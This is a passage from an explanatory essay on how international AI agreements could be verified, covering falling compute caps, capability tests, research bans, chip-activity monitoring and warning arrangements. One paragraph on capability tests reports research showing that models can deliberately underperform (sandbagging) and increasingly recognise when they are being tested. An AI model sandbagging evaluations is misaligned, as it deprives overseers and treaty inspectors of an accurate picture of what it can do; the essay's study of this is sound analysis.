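The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but has no negotiated verification protocol. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights, scored above the average for high-risk agreements on verification. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on strict verification because each had equal incentive and ability to demand it from the other. Agreements among many countries generally had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

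The evidence is limited because the researchers produced the scores during a two-day event in April 2026 and chose the weights themselves. The scores also measure how much checking an agreement provides for, not whether what it counts is a good guide to military power. START has the highest score, but its inspectors could count a missile's warheads without learning how accurate those warheads were.

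Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting requirements for leading AI models more readily than deep access to the systems and their training data. Political symmetry may make stricter verification possible between the United States and China, as it did between the Cold War superpowers. But in Gan's model, two countries of nearly equal strength also need the most monitoring, because they have the least time to respond.

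## What could be verified besides quantities

The parties to an AI agreement have alternatives to a fixed cap. They could lower the cap as algorithms improve, limit what models can do, restrict research, or check how data centres use their chips. They could also do without a cap and agree to warn each other about large projects.

### Caps that fall as algorithms improve

A treaty could offset better algorithms by lowering its cap as they improve, but the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. MIRI's draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. If efficiency tripled every year, the equivalent would be about five after one year and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI doubts that governments could do this and thinks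 it would be wrong to try.

The parties could fix the cuts to the cap in advance or agree on each one when it became necessary. Under a fixed schedule, the next cut takes effect even if the parties disagree, whereas if each cut needs agreement, a disagreement leaves the old cap in force. But to set a schedule, negotiators have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If they planned for threefold annual growth in efficiency and the true rate was sixfold, the cap would be 16 times too high after four years. A schedule also wouldn't adjust to sudden advances. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

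MIRI chose to have the agreement's limits reviewed. The Director-General of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the limit on unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has a 15-member council, which would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then decide by majority. That removes the veto, but the United States and China may be less willing to join an agreement in which other countries can outvote them.

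A lower cap on training compute can restore the original limit on the most capable model anyone may train, but it cannot remove one side's lead. Suppose one country's algorithms become ten times as efficient as its rival's, and the parties cut the cap tenfold. The leader's largest legal training run would then have the effective compute the treaty first allowed, and the rival's would have a tenth of that. Both countries might therefore have reasons to veto the cut.

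### Tests of what a model can do

A limit on capability would address quality more directly. For example, a treaty could ban any model that completes a standard simulated attack on a company's network, and inspectors would run the simulation to check. The website's draft gives its agency some power of this kind. The agency could request copies of a model during any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and order a pause if the model showed worrisome abilities. Its staff could also test finished models to help decide whether the treaty's thresholds needed to change. Other governments might receive a summary of the results but would not get access to the model.

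Inspectors would need to know they had the right model, since a developer could hand over a weak one and keep a better one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the test match those the developer trained or deployed. The test could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government.

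Even the right model can do worse in a test than in use. The inspectors may give it too little inference compute or poor software tools, or the developer may train it further after they leave. A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers prompted models to aim for chosen scores on a knowledge test and found that those with stronger reasoning were more susceptible to sandbagging. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that models are getting better at recognizing tests and concludes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

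Missile tests had a similar weakness, since a flight with ten reentry vehicles did not prove that ten was the missile's maximum. But a government would hesitate to rely on a load it had never openly flight-tested, whereas an AI developer can privately learn what its model can do and show inspectors weaker performance. Inspectors can therefore use a high score to prove a violation but cannot confirm compliance from a low one.

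Scher suggests a more modest use for tests, as an alarm. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain suggests that someone has broken the rules. But researchers cannot yet predict accurately how much capability a given amount of compute and data will produce, so a gain would only justify an investigation. The tests would also miss any project that never showed its models to inspectors.

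Another option is to restrict what a model is trained on. Scher mentions a possible rule that would cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability, to prevent models from automating AI research. The share of code in a data set is easier to measure than an ability, but methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready.

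Inspectors would also have to keep learning. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997, whereas AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. People qualified to make that judgment may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year in industry, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

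### Restrictions on research

MIRI would restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that a compute cap would stay effective for longer. The website's draft also covers research on better AI chips, ways of training on scattered or consumer hardware, and kinds of AI that do not use machine learning. The agency would divide this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. MIRI's paper adds a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only those.

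An effective ban would stop the improvements that a compute cap permits, but compliance would be very hard to check. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those advances with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. MIRI's draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored and requires no approval for training runs up to ten times as large. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

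Later stages of research are easier to detect, because researchers need larger experiments to find out which ideas work in large models. If they ran these experiments in a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice a technique that was not on the approved list. A government could avoid this by using a secret data centre of its own, which Scher regards as the hardest problem for verification.

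Scher lists 28 possible verification measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards whistleblowers with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers or work full-time inside AI companies, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors would not have to watch many. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will need few people, and there will be few potential whistleblowers.

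A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed some of it. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. If the growth rate of efficiency fell in proportion, efficiency would grow by about 1 to 12 percent a year instead of tripling, and the parties would rarely need to lower the cap. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because a tenth of the researchers usually make more than a tenth of the progress.

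These measures would intrude on people much more than counting chips does. Under the website's draft, the agency could monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Parties would also dispute what the ban covers, since a method that makes a model cheaper to run may also make training more efficient.

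### Checks on what chips are doing

A treaty could allow data centres to run existing models but forbid them to train large new ones. Inspectors would need to confirm that operators had declared their work truthfully, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that the chips were doing nothing else, and that no one had hidden a data centre. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that each check relies on several methods.

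| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Detailed records of what each chip ran | Both sides must trust the chips, and some older ones may need replacing |
| Taps on network connections | Data passing between chips | Needs new equipment that both sides have vetted |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for a site's total activity | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
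| Whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

To use the sensors, inspectors would start with the operator's list of jobs. They would rerun a random sample on computers both sides trusted, and use power readings to check that the listed jobs accounted for nearly all of the site's activity. The remaining chip time would have to be too little for a serious violation.

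Sampling requires few checks. If 1 percent of the records are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Power readings pose a harder problem. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the chips running at half speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over three weeks. If the sensors had a 1 percent margin of error, an operator could leave this work out of the records, and no amount of sampling would find it.

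Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. By a simple calculation, 128 H100s running a model with 10<sup>11</sup> weights would produce less than one megabyte of text a second. To train a model together, several groups would have to exchange updates to its weights, and one full update at two bytes per weight would be 200 gigabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates.

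This would not prevent all illegal training. A single group of 128 H100s running at half speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in six months without an outside connection. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which is why the website's draft would restrict that research. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model learning to reason spends much of its training generating answers.

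Most of these methods are at an early stage. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) presents measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip and refers to a collection of 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings, each five seconds long. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to a real inspection by using a chip's electrical current to check declared work, and cites recordings of training hidden among answers to users. Identifying the work done in a data centre with thousands of chips doing different jobs would be much harder.

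Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of development but that physical access can often replace missing technology. Designers of agreements seem to share this view. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors, four include devices on or beside the chips, and three include rerunning declared work. The website's draft would require an operator to turn off a site's chips if inspectors could not tell what the site was doing.

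### Warnings instead of a cap

Countries that cannot agree on limits could still agree to tell each other what they are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* distinguishes arms control from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. It suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, and supports discussion of confidence-building measures among the leading AI countries. MIRI would also start with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement it proposes.

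Countries could announce large training runs in advance and report when a model passes an agreed test of hacking ability. This would give the other side more time to repair its networks or protect its missiles, though it would not restrict how good models became. It would also require little or no inspection.

The parties would still have to decide what triggered a warning. If the trigger was the size of a training run, a country with a much better algorithm could stay below the threshold. If the trigger was a test score, the country could run the test privately and not report the result. Warnings therefore work best between countries that are more worried about misunderstanding each other than about being cheated.

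### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The closer an inspection comes to measuring quality, the more it reveals of what a government wants to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no inspection can do both, the states cannot reach an agreement even if both would prefer one.

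Nuclear inspectors sometimes avoided this trade-off by asking a narrow question. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that no departing truck carried an SS-20.

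The trade-off is more severe for AI models. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while one who saw inside a missile might only learn how to attack it or build a better one. Training code and data are almost as sensitive as weights, because they could show a rival how to build its own model. Counting chips reveals much less, mainly how much computing power a country has and where.

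Several proposals are modeled on the neutron detector. Inspectors could rerun a job or test a model inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the job or model obeyed the rules. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) seeks to avoid that requirement by fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The fingerprints would help establish that the operator's records were complete. The paper does not address whether the declared work is compliant, and someone would still have to examine the work to judge that.

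### Whether counting suits a general-purpose technology

Some critics think no agreement of this kind could work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. (According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section where this claim appears.) Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that competition in it depends on chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

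They also expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to comply. They would prefer the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, software and talent.

The point about uses is strong. Neither counting chips nor checking whether they are used for training or inference can distinguish phishing from legal work. But a cap on training does not depend on that distinction, because it restricts which models exist, whatever people later do with them.

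Their claim that inspectors could not monitor computing power is less convincing, because their own policy depends on controlling it. They cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip supply chain could last five to ten years. The concentration of suppliers that makes this control possible would also help a treaty agency track new chips. However, they show that chips get past export controls, for example through an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Smugglers could undermine a treaty in the same way, though inspectors would have a better chance of finding the chips.

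Verification would not address another of their objections, that states may not act on evidence of a violation. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it.

For some time, a count can still make a large violation difficult to hide. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, a secret project would need about 6,400 H100s running at half speed, which would cost roughly $200 million at 2025 prices. If efficiency tripled every year, a project starting two years later could get the same result with about 710 chips. One starting four years later would need about 80, at a cost of $2.5 million, and inspectors would have to find ten standard servers.
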